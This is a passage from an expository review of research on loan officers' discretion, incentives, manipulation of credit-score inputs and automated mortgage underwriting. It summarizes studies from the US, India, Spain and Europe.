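Ben-David and colleagues conclude that lenders kept using their old models until they realized the models were unreliable. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), attributed the fall in lending mainly to a shortage of money. Online lenders don't take deposits, so they depend on investors and credit lines, and that funding can disappear when existing loans lose value.

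Some of the evidence in the earlier version fits a shortage of money well. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally dropped out first, and more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom the others turned down. The chance of an offer also fell by a similar amount for strong and weak applicants. But lenders with risky borrowers may have had more reason to distrust their models, and a lender that no longer trusted its model would probably turn away strong applicants too. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be right.

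The study measures how many loans lenders offered, not how well those loans performed, so it can't show that officers would have chosen better borrowers. It does suggest that a lender with no one to review individual cases can respond crudely when it distrusts a model. Managers who stop lending for that reason are in effect making a high-side override for every applicant the model would have accepted.

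A lender can't easily add reviewers once a crisis begins. In Khoei's study, lenders that already used both analysts and automated models reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began. Khoei suggests that their analysts had little spare time and that new ones would have taken too long to train. A lender that wants people to step in when its model fails may therefore have to employ more analysts than it needs in normal times.

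## How pay, rotation and accountability change loan officers' decisions

Having enough officers to review loans helps a lender only if the officers have reason to review them well. Several studies examine banks that changed how they paid or supervised officers. Most measure lending decisions in general, and only one, from Spain, counts how often officers overruled a recommendation.

### Paying officers by loan volume

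In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks tried a new pay scheme on about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division, all of whom had been on fixed salaries. The bank cut the chosen officers' salaries by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers later found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5% of their approvals.

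Agarwal and Ben-David compared officers in the pilot with those who stayed on salary, using about 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005. The bank selected officers for the pilot based on which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. This selection wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans looked alike in the year before the pilot.

The bank hoped its officers would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. The number of loans still rose by 31%, and the average loan size by 15%. Of the loans made under the bonus, 5.2% fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2% of the salaried officers' loans, a 24% increase. After adjustment for the officer, industry and month, the gap was 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. If the bank's usual loans would still have defaulted at 4.2%, the extra ones must have defaulted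 at about 8%. The bank returned everyone to a fixed salary in 2006, after its risk managers warned that defaults were higher than expected.

These figures come from the 2017 revision of the study. *Perverse Incentives at the Banks* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009) appears to describe the same pilot. It reports the same 24% rise in defaults but a 44% rise in the number of loans, so accounts based on it make the effect on lending look larger.

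Borrowers approved under the bonus had credit scores as good as other borrowers' and paid similar interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers had stopped acting on unfavorable soft information, since the recorded facts didn't explain the extra defaults. Suppose two shop owners have the same score, but one mentions in her interview that her landlord won't renew the lease. A salaried officer might lend only to the other owner, while an officer paid by volume lends to both, so the average score of approved borrowers stays the same but defaults rise.

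Other evidence for this is mixed. Officers on the bonus gave outside credit scores about twice as much weight as before. They gave their own risk ratings, which partly record soft information, only a third as much weight as before, but that drop could be due to chance. Larger loans also explain some of the defaults. Under the bonus, 17% of loans exceeded the borrower's request, compared with about 3% otherwise. Such loans defaulted 2.8 percentage points more often even among salaried officers, so this shift could account for about 0.4 of the 1.2 points.

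At a bank with a score cutoff, refusing the shop owner who is losing her lease would be a high-side override. Paying loan officers by volume seems to have discouraged such refusals, so a bank that tracked only low-side overrides could have missed the problem.

The pilot also made statistical predictions less useful. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a default model to the bank's 2004 data. In 2005, it predicted defaults on the salaried officers' loans but not on the loans made under the bonus. The model failed mainly for loans that were unusually large or exceeded the borrower's request, because the 2004 data contained few such loans. A bank that changes its officers' pay may therefore need to recheck its default model, even if the same kinds of people apply.

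### Rewards for good loans and penalties for bad ones

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, tested whether changing loan officers' bonuses would improve their decisions. About 200 loan officers recruited from Indian banks reviewed real small-business loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The officers read the files but couldn't contact the borrowers, and they weren't given a score-based recommendation. The experiment therefore measures how well officers screen applicants from hard information, not how they use overrides.

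The officers made more than 14,000 decisions, mostly under one of three pay schemes. The last column of the table follows from the payments and shows the highest default risk at which approving a loan would pay the officer more than declining it:

| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Worth approving up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | 50% risk |
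| Large reward and penalty | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | 33% risk |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | Any risk |

The volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the small reward. Officers could have earned the most by approving every application without reading it, but they still turned some down. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers did so because they cared about their careers or reputations.

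The penalty scheme reduced total approvals only slightly but cut approvals of loans that had gone bad by about 11 percentage points. Profit rose by about $150 to $175 per approved loan, or roughly 3% of the median loan. The officers also worked harder. In sessions where they had to pay 3 rupees to open each additional section of a file, those facing the penalty opened about one more section than those on the small reward.

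That extra effort disappeared when officers had to wait three months for their money. The delay had less effect on the profitability of their loans, and that effect could be due to chance. Loans approved under the volume bonus were somewhat more profitable when the bonus was delayed than when it was paid at once, so the delay may even have helped in that case.

The researchers could pay loan officers immediately because they already knew which borrowers had repaid. A real bank has to wait to find out, which is a serious obstacle. Even on these small loans, it took five months for 90% of the eventual defaults to appear.

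It is also hard to make penalties large enough. For an officer to have the same 10% break-even point as the bank in the earlier example, the penalty for a bad loan would have to be nine times the reward for a good one. Few officers could afford that, and a bank can't collect money they don't have. At the start of a session, Cole and colleagues gave some officers 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions, but this had only modest effects on effort and profits.

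The volume bonus also led officers to give the same applications better risk ratings, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay. They may have looked less carefully for problems, or wanted their ratings to match their approvals. A bank that uses officers' own risk assessments to review their overrides could therefore judge those overrides to be safer than they are. Volume pay can also lead officers to alter the facts they enter.

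Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. The penalty scheme increased the number of sections officers opened by 23%, but an officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, regardless of the pay scheme.

### Who discovers the bad news

Rotating loan officers can also make it harder for them to hide problems. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned borrowers to new officers. Officers tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their ability. When they expected a reassignment, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news about borrowers' chances of repaying.

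Loan officers who will soon hand over their accounts have more reason to report problems, because reporting a problem yourself does less damage to your career than having a successor expose it. Suppose an officer has approved a loan to a builder who is now running out of work. Reporting this would lower her reputation by 2 points, and being caught hiding it would lower it by 5. If she expects to keep the account and sees a 30% chance that anyone will find out, her average loss from staying silent is 1.5 points, so she says nothing. If a successor will take over next month and has an 80% chance of noticing, her average loss from staying silent is 4 points, so she does better to report the problem now.

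Hertzberg and colleagues measured reports on borrowers, not overrides. But the same pressure could apply to an officer who approves an applicant who scores below the cutoff and knows that a colleague will take over the file.

Rotation can backfire, however. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that it disciplines officers only if the bank can tell who was at fault. If a loan goes bad soon after a handover, the first officer can blame the second for neglecting the borrower, and the second can say the loan was bad from the start. The bank may be able to settle the dispute with hard information but not with soft information, so the paper predicts that both officers will make less effort. Rotation may therefore work worst for the overrides that depend most on an officer's private knowledge, unless the officer records the reasons at the time.

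Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar studied a randomized introduction of scores to credit committees, the groups of bank staff who decide on loans together. The score gave a committee information about the applicant, but it also served as a check on the committee's effort. For example, if a committee can't reach a decision on an applicant whose score suggests an easy case, its managers have a reason to ask why.

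An accurate score may make people careless when they can simply copy it, as in Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, but it may increase their effort when superiors use it to question their work. The committee experiment covered decisions in general, so it doesn't show whether this kind of checking improves overrides.

### Women and men who overruled the same system

The study that counts overrides directly, *Gender and Credit Risk* (Reynal-Querol and Montalvo, 2020), uses records of about 380,000 mortgage and personal loan applications between 2000 and 2012 from several Spanish lenders that merged into one bank. For each application, the officer saw a risk score and a recommendation based on the bank's credit policies, such as a limit on how much of a home's value it would lend.

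Officers could override the system's advice to reject an application only in "exceptional cases", but before 2009 they approved about 80% of the applications it advised against. They had to choose a reason for each override from a list, and the most common was that the applicant might bring the bank future business. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 20% of their salary, and 60% of the bonus depended on the number of loans they approved.

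Men and women received applications with nearly identical scores and recommendations. The table shows how often they approved them and how often the loans later fell at least 90 days behind. The approval rates are unadjusted and cover all years, while the late-payment rates are for loans made before 2009 and adjust for the score and year:

| System's recommendation | Approved by women | Approved by men | Late, women's loans | Late, men's loans |
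|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 99% | 99% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Positive | 98% | 98% | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Neutral | 94% | 96% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Negative | 70% | 85% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Very negative | 59% | 67% | 17.0% | 24.1% |

Before 2009, female loan officers rejected 35% of the applications that the system advised against, and male officers rejected 19%. Adjusting for the score and year reduced the gap in overrides to 5 or 6 percentage points. That is too small to explain why men's overrides turned out so much worse, so men were probably also worse at choosing which applicants to approve against the system's advice.

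Overall, loans approved by women had a delinquency rate about 15% lower than loans approved by men. Women's closer compliance with the system's recommendations, which Reynal-Querol and Montalvo give as the explanation, can account for only part of this gap. The system advised against only about 13% of applications. Men and women approved almost equal shares of the rest, yet men's loans in that group became delinquent about 1 percentage point more often. I calculate from the averages in the paper that roughly half of the overall gap comes from loans on which both groups followed the system.

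*Gender and Banking* (2009), a study of a commercial bank in Albania, supports this reading. Loans handled by female loan officers were also less likely to become problematic, even though women and men accepted applicants at similar rates and women did not get safer borrowers. Women may have chosen better among similar applicants or followed up more closely after lending.

After 2008, the Spanish bank banned approvals that went against a negative recommendation, and the difference between men's and women's loans was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with overrides having caused the difference. But the bank tightened other rules at the same time and made far fewer loans, so the later estimates are imprecise.

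Managers at the bank told the researchers that a bad loan did more damage to a woman's career than to a man's, which would give women a stronger reason to follow the system. The records fit this account. Among officers of the same age and share of bad loans, men were 34% less likely than women to lose their position in a given period. Each additional percentage point of bad loans raised the risk of losing the position by about 7% for women and about 3% for men. These figures measure the penalty for bad loans, whether or not the officer had overruled the system to make them.

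Greater general caution alone is unlikely to explain why women followed the system more than men did. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo estimate that, to explain the gap in rejections, the difference in risk aversion would have to be ten times the largest one in a review of earlier experiments. Their estimate depends on a simple model of how officers weigh risk.

### What incentives imply for the quality of overrides

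Pay can change how good an officer's overrides are, even when the officer has the same information. A bank that pays for volume therefore can't conclude that its officers know nothing useful just because its low-side overrides default too often. In the New England pilot, officers seem to have had useful information and stopped acting on it. A ban on overrides would have prevented some bad approvals, but it would also have stopped officers from refusing applicants who only looked good on paper. The bank addressed the cause by returning to a fixed salary.

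Penalties for bad loans, by contrast, can make officers too strict. The female officers at the Spanish bank had fewer late payers, but their delinquency rate doesn't count any good borrowers they turned away. Cole and colleagues partly accounted for this lost business by calculating profit per application reviewed, counting a refusal as zero. The penalty scheme still appeared to raise profit, but the result was statistically significant in only one of their two estimates.

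A bank could try to balance the two pressures by rewarding both volume and repayment, as the Chinese lender did in July 2024. The Indian experiment suggests that the volume part of the bonus will influence officers more than its formal weight implies, because they can earn it at once, while repayment takes months to observe.

The link between officers' incentives and their overrides is still partly inferred. The American and Indian studies changed officers' pay without counting overrides, and the Spanish study, which did count them, didn't vary the penalties officers faced.

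## Changing an application's inputs to pass a credit cutoff

A bank can ban overrides, as the Spanish bank did after 2008, and still leave its officers a lot of discretion. An officer who wants to make a loan and also enters the applicant's income and debts can change those figures until the score passes. The bank's records then show an applicant above the cutoff and no override.

Changing the inputs is in one way worse than an open override, because the bank can't pick out these loans later to check how they turned out. The altered figures also enter the data the bank will use to build its next score.

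### An applicant ten points short

The car buyer from the earlier example scored 630 at a bank with a cutoff of 640. Suppose each $1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 5 points. If the officer leaves out her $2,000 store-card balance, she scores 640 and gets the loan. For an applicant at 560, the officer would have to hide $16,000 of debt, which is harder to do unnoticed, and an applicant at 650 already passes. Altered applications therefore tend to come from just below the cutoff and land at or just above it.

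Now suppose 100 applicants score 640 to 649, with a default rate of 8%, and another 100 score 630 to 639, with a default rate of 12%. Officers alter the figures for half of the lower group, without regard to risk. As before, the bank gains $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one:

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really scored 640–649 | 100 | 8 | 8% | $20,000 |
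| Moved up from 630–639 | 50 | 6 | 12% | −$10,000 |
| Everyone recorded at 640–649 | 150 | 14 | 9.3% | $10,000 |

The score now underestimates risk just above the cutoff, but it is as accurate as before at 700, where nobody had a reason to change the inputs. Loans near the cutoff are still profitable, so a manager who checks only profitability would miss the problem. If the bank rebuilds its score from these records, the new score will also give too little weight to low debts, which hurts applicants whose debts really are low.

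The officers may have altered figures only for applicants they rightly trusted, using soft information in the only way the bank had left them. To find out, the bank needs to know which figures changed and how the loans turned out.

### A European bank that allowed no overrides

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl had both kinds of data for almost a quarter of a million consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The more detailed results here come from their 2013 draft, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*.

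The bank rated applicants from 1 (safest) to 24 using only hard information. Officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating, which the researchers call a scoring trial. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. One risk-management system stored every trial, but most officers didn't know this and the bank rarely looked at those records.

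Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so the main incentive was to get an applicant past the cutoff.

One afternoon in May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch worse than the cutoff of 11. Eleven minutes later, the officer raised the income to €1,950, but the rating did not change. Over the next two minutes, the officer cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11, changed them to €19,000 and got a 12, then put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

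A change in the cutoff shows that this was part of a pattern. Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. In January 2009, it tightened the cutoff to 11 because of the economy but did not change officers' sales targets. Applicants first rated 12 now failed, and their average number of trials rose from 1.9 to 2.8. The average barely changed for applicants first rated 11, who still passed, and fell from 3.2 to 2.7 for those first rated 15, who were now much further from passing.

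About 16% of the applications that failed the first trial passed on the last one, while only 0.4% of those that passed at first ended up failing. The draft's figures imply that officers moved roughly 5,600 applications above the cutoff, or 2.3% of the total. Some of these changes must have been honest corrections, but the count also misses any false figures officers entered on the first trial. If officers did that often, first ratings would bunch above the cutoff. They didn't, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a modest amount.

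The default rates help separate corrections from manipulation. If officers were fixing mistakes, the final rating should be as accurate after five trials as after one. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within a year:

| Final rating | One or two trials | Three or more trials |
|---|---|---|
| 14, at the cutoff (2008) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 12, two notches safer (2008) | 5.2% | 5.7%* |
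| 11, at the cutoff (2009–10) | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 9, two notches safer (2009–10) | 2.8% | 2.6%* |

*The difference from one or two trials could easily be due to chance.

Extra trials were associated with clearly higher defaults only at the cutoff, where officers had the most to gain. Defaults were also higher when the trials followed each other quickly and when officers had reduced the debts or expenses entered for the customer. Increases in the income entered were not clearly associated with default. The bank required a document such as a salary certificate to support a higher income, but an officer could lower the debts simply by leaving some out.

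These officers don't seem to have been using good private information. The first rating helped predict default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. In the published version, Berg and colleagues find that manipulation was widespread across officers and that low performers did more of it toward the end of the year. They estimate that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

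### Mortgages just above a score of 620

A cluster of bad loans just above a credit cutoff doesn't prove that anyone changed the figures. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found such a cluster just above a FICO score of 620 in American subprime mortgages. FICO, the standard American credit score, uses credit bureau records and leaves out income and assets, so a loan officer can't raise it by entering a higher salary.

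Keys and colleagues studied more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had securitized, or sold to investors in bundles. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, there were about twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5%.

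Keys and colleagues argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, so lenders expected to sell these loans and made less effort to learn things investors couldn't see, such as how secure a borrower's income was. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have misreported information. The number of fully documented loans jumped similarly at 600, but default rates did not differ significantly across that cutoff, perhaps because the documents left lenders less to discover.

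Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked less above 620 but dispute the reason. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had told lenders to review applicants below 620 more closely. Such a rule can make sense even for a lender that keeps all its loans. Suppose a default costs $10,000, and a detailed review costs $100 and catches half of the people who would default. The review is worth its cost only if the risk of default is above 2%. Borrowers with a risk just under 2% therefore get no review and default at a rate of about 2%, while those with a risk just over 2% are reviewed, and about 1% of those approved default.

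Bubb and Kaufman also used data that included loans the lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders securitized did not. Keys and his co-authors replied that the result came from mixing two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern in loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

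Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both securitized and bank-held loans and again concluded that securitization had affected the screening of poorly documented subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence seriously undermines using the jump at 620 to measure the effect of securitization, but it doesn't show that securitization was harmless. On either account, lenders' screening effort changed at the cutoff, and loans just above it did worse than their scores implied. So a bank that sees this pattern in its own loans can't conclude that its officers are cheating unless it also has a record of what they entered.

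### Default models that failed as lenders changed

Lenders' behavior can also undermine a model's predictions for borrowers far from any cutoff. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that as securitization grew, lenders increasingly judged borrowers only on the facts they had to report to investors. Borrowers who looked the same on paper then became riskier over time.

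In their 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized a smaller share of their loans, and applied it to later mortgages. The model predicted that about 6% of 2004 loans would default within two years, but 13.9% did. For 2006 loans, it underestimated the default rate by 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the 2006 error to 15.1 points.

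Falling house prices explain part of the error. But when the researchers gave the model the actual later change in house prices, which no lender could have known, about half of the error remained. Within the earlier period, the model's average error was close to zero for poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information should matter most. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which also fits the explanation. The New England bank's default model failed in a similar way when the bank began paying its officers by volume.

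Rajan and colleagues' explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, but if more applicants exaggerated their incomes over these years, the model would also have underestimated defaults for that reason, especially on loans with little documentation.

### Misreporting by borrowers, brokers and sellers

Some borrowers misreported their assets. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round numbers than just below. Someone with $48,000, for example, might write $50,000. On average, 20% of borrowers became delinquent, but the rate was almost 25 percentage points higher among those who reported assets just above a round number. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

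People who round up their savings probably also have other problems that the application doesn't show, since a missing $2,000 could hardly cause so many delinquencies. Garmaise found that adding signs of rounding up to a risk model helped it identify more delinquent loans. The model then also misclassified some safe loans, because a borrower who really has $50,000 looks the same as one who rounded up.

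Borrowers also lied about whether they would live in the home. In a Philadelphia Fed working paper by Elul, Payne and Tilson, investors who falsely claimed to be owner-occupants accounted for nearly a sixth of the loans in default by the end of 2008.

Brokers, who find borrowers for a lender and help them apply, are another possible source of bad information. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) found that brokers for a major American mortgage bank tended to bring in lower-quality loans, while low documentation led to falsified borrower information. But recorded characteristics explained more than three-quarters of the difference in delinquency between brokers' loans and the bank's own, so the bank could have seen most of the extra risk in its files.

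False information can also enter after the loan is made. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, contend that firms selling mortgages to investors misstated facts such as whether the borrower lived in the home. Watching loan officers more closely would do little to prevent misstatements made at that stage.

### Detecting altered inputs

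The European bank already had the most direct tool for detecting changed inputs, a log of every figure its officers entered. The loans it would have flagged at the cutoff were riskier, but about 90% of those from 2009 and 2010 were still sound a year later. Repeated trials are therefore a better reason to check a file than to refuse a loan. Most of the officers also didn't know the log existed. If they had known, some might have stopped, and others might have worked out the figures they needed before entering anything.

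A limit on rescoring would have interrupted the officer who tried five sets of figures in May 2009. But it would also block honest corrections, and it might not stop an experienced officer, who may need only one change to pass. The bank set no such limit, so its records can't show how well one would work. The bank checked the documents behind a random sample of loans, but manipulation was still widespread. Requiring evidence for any reduction in debts after a failed trial might have prevented more of it, since officers could make those changes without paperwork.

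A lender can also give some of the work to people who don't earn a commission. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for loans it considered risky. Near the threshold for requiring this approval, involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half. This is strong evidence for separating approval from sales, although the risk managers may also have turned away good borrowers. The study didn't test whether someone other than the salesperson should enter the data.

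A second reviewer may also encourage the first to exaggerate. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that small-business loan officers proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and partly reversed the inflation. If reviewers lower every rating out of habit, an honest loan officer's clients will look riskier than they are.

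Lenders can avoid some of these problems by getting data from a third party, such as an employer, a tax office or a credit bureau. At the European bank, the parts of the rating based on credit bureau data and account history hardly changed between trials, while the part based on income, expenses, assets and debts improved. Garmaise found a smaller gap for borrowers in general than for those with unverified assets, which also suggests that verification helps. Neither result comes from an experiment that tested verification, and if a lender verifies only income, officers may alter the debt figures instead.

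Checking paper documents is becoming less reliable. The Australian financial regulator ASIC has warned that AI is accelerating financial fraud (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have ‘chilling effect’ on consumers*). In a survey of 1,018 Australians, nearly one in five said they had used AI on loan documents, most often to alter bank statements, employment documents and payslips (Martin, 2026, *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*). The survey doesn't show how many of these documents lenders accepted as genuine.

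Australian brokers arrange 81.6% of new home loans. Martin (2026), in *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*, reports that the brokers' industry bodies now advise them to pause, verify and escalate when a document looks altered. The bodies also support verification based on the applicant's consent. If the lender gets the figures straight from the applicant's bank or employer, a forged payslip is of little use. But an officer can still type in different figures unless the verified ones go directly into the score.

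## Automated and manual mortgage underwriting in the United States

Most American mortgage lenders enter an applicant's figures into software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The software usually either approves the application or sends it to a person, so it determines which applications are left to human discretion. The two companies have changed the rules for which applications go to a person several times since the 1990s, and so has the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, many of them for borrowers with low credit scores. Each change provides some evidence of what human review adds.

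### From rulebooks to statistical models

Before the 1990s, underwriters checked each application against fixed limits, such as a maximum share of income that could go to debt payments. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that applications near a limit still required judgment. For example, an underwriter might have to decide whether a large down payment made up for heavy debts. But few mortgages default, so no underwriter saw enough defaults to learn how much weight to give each risk.

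A refinancing boom in 1992 and 1993 overwhelmed this system. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports that approved loans took two months to close on average. By then, some companies were already writing software that imitated human underwriters. The lender Countrywide began developing its system in 1991 and based the rules on expert underwriters' decisions, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). Such programs were fast and consistent, but their developers had given little thought to whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound.

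Freddie Mac used records of past loans to predict default. It released Loan Prospector, now called Loan Product Advisor, on February 14, 1995. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time, but the early versions mostly automated the company's existing manual rules.

Loan Prospector evaluated 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 7.38 million in 2001, according to Freddie Mac (2002). Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reports that by 2002, about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through one of the two systems or a lender's own. Many lenders used the systems even for loans they planned to keep, because approval showed that a loan met a standard the whole industry recognized.

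### What happens to an application

An "accept" from Loan Prospector meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" or "refer" meant the lender had to investigate further before selling the loan. Freddie Mac's current rules are similar. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a summary on the website Homebuyer.com, an "accept" also relieves the lender of some liability, while a "caution" requires a full manual review. The underwriter then has to conclude that the borrower's credit history, the borrower's ability to pay and the property are acceptable, both separately and together.

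In a manual review, the underwriter looks for compensating factors, strengths that offset a weakness. In 1995, for example, Freddie Mac told lenders that a credit score of 720 or more could make up for somewhat high debts, provided the underwriter confirmed that the borrower's credit was excellent.

The software's exact formula is secret, but Freddie Mac also produced a one-page worksheet that gives an idea of how such a formula works. It added up points for risk, and a loan passed with 15 or fewer. Suppose a couple with a credit score of 640 want a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage with 10% down. The table, based on points that Foote and colleagues report, compares them with the same couple if they had more savings, and with a borrower who has excellent credit but heavy debts:

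| | The couple | The couple with more savings | Borrower with heavy debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down payment | 10%: 0 | 10%: 0 | 10%: 0 |
| Credit score | 640: +17 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 32.6%: 0 | Under 32.6%: 0 | Over 50.5%: +30 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 months: 0 | 5 months: −6 | 2–3 months: 0 |
| **Total** | **17 (fails)** | **11 (passes)** | **14 (passes)** |

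The extra savings are a compensating factor, and the worksheet includes them without requiring anyone to use judgment. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, made this case for statistical underwriting in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, arguing that the old guidelines gave lenders no way to offset a weakness with a strength, or to notice when several small risks added up to a large one.

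So a person is most useful for considering facts that the formula doesn't score. If the couple's application came back as a "caution", an underwriter might learn that they have paid rent as high as the new mortgage payment for years. *FHA Manual Underwriting Mortgage Guidelines*, from the mortgage firm Gustan Cho Associates, includes rent history and savings among the things an underwriter considers for an FHA loan. But the underwriter can't count income that the borrower can't document.

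A "caution" puts the couple's application closer to the "Maybe" pile that Longhofer describes. Approving them would not quite be a low-side override, because the software didn't recommend rejecting them.

### Freddie Mac's test of its underwriters

In 1995, Freddie Mac bought nearly 1,000 mortgages from a major lender as part of an affordable-housing program. The lender's underwriters had approved them manually in 1993 and 1994. After Freddie Mac's quality-control staff found that the loans fell outside its guidelines, the company had them reassessed in two ways. Scoring 700 of them on the worksheet took a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all the loans and also passed about half, but often different ones.

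John Straka reported the results in 2000. Over the first three years, the loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed, and nine times the rate of payments at least 30 days late. Straka wrote that the underwriters' six-month review had worked "not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The loans the underwriters failed did about as well as the ones they passed.

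In a 2002 article, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn compared the underwriters' ratings with those that two versions of Loan Prospector would have given the same loans. The table shows how often each group of loans fell 90 days behind by mid-2001, with the average for all the loans set at 1:

| Loan Prospector | Underwriters | Share of loans (1995 version) | Late payment (1995 version) | Share of loans (2000 version) | Late payment (2000 version) |
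|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Among the loans that the 1995 version accepted, borrowers fell behind equally often whether or not the underwriters liked the loan. Among the loans it marked "caution", the ones the underwriters liked did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. These underwriters resemble Officer C in the earlier example, whose adjustments didn't predict repayment.

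The 2000 version accepted 87% of the loans, and those loans had a late-payment rate of 0.70, compared with 1.04 for the 52% that the underwriters accepted. But Freddie Mac had several more years of repayment data to learn from by 2000, so the 1995 version is the fairer comparison.

Selective labels are less of a problem in this test than in most studies, because the lender had already made every loan and Freddie Mac could see how each one turned out. However, the lender's underwriters had approved all of them and may have turned away the worst applicants. The test also provides little evidence about soft information, because Freddie Mac's reviewers were rereading files long after the loans were made. All the loans came from one lender and had already raised concerns. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product, and its employees published the results.

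Freddie Mac approved more borrowers as it gained confidence in the software. In 2001, it loosened Loan Prospector's standards after finding that some loans on the border between prime and subprime had performed well. Gates and colleagues estimate that the 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of the applications that low- and moderate-income households submitted in 2002, while the 2002 version accepted 83%.

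### Did automation cause the credit boom?

This loosening raises the question of whether automated underwriting helped cause the housing boom that ended in 2007. Part of the change concerned income. Freddie Mac's researchers described a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted a $105,500 home. Many lenders would have refused her because the payments would take nearly 45% of her income, but automated underwriting got her approved in three days.

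The models allowed such loans because the share of income going to debt payments does little to predict default. Many defaults follow a later shock, such as losing a job, and a borrower with no income can't pay the mortgage even if the payments were once easily affordable.

Foote and colleagues looked for the effects of this change in the relationship between income and borrowing. For each year, they estimated

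log(new mortgage) = *α* + *β* × log(income)

If *β* is 0.5, a household with 10% more income takes out a mortgage about 5% larger. When lenders relax their income limits, lower-income households can borrow more, so *β* should fall.

*β* fell during the 1990s, and homeownership rose most among young people who had been to college, whose incomes were still low but likely to grow. Government policies to widen homeownership may explain some of the decline, but *β* stayed low after those policies changed. In the 2000s, *β* stopped falling, and mortgages grew at all income levels. Foote and colleagues conclude that automation loosened credit in the 1990s, while the later boom came from the widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

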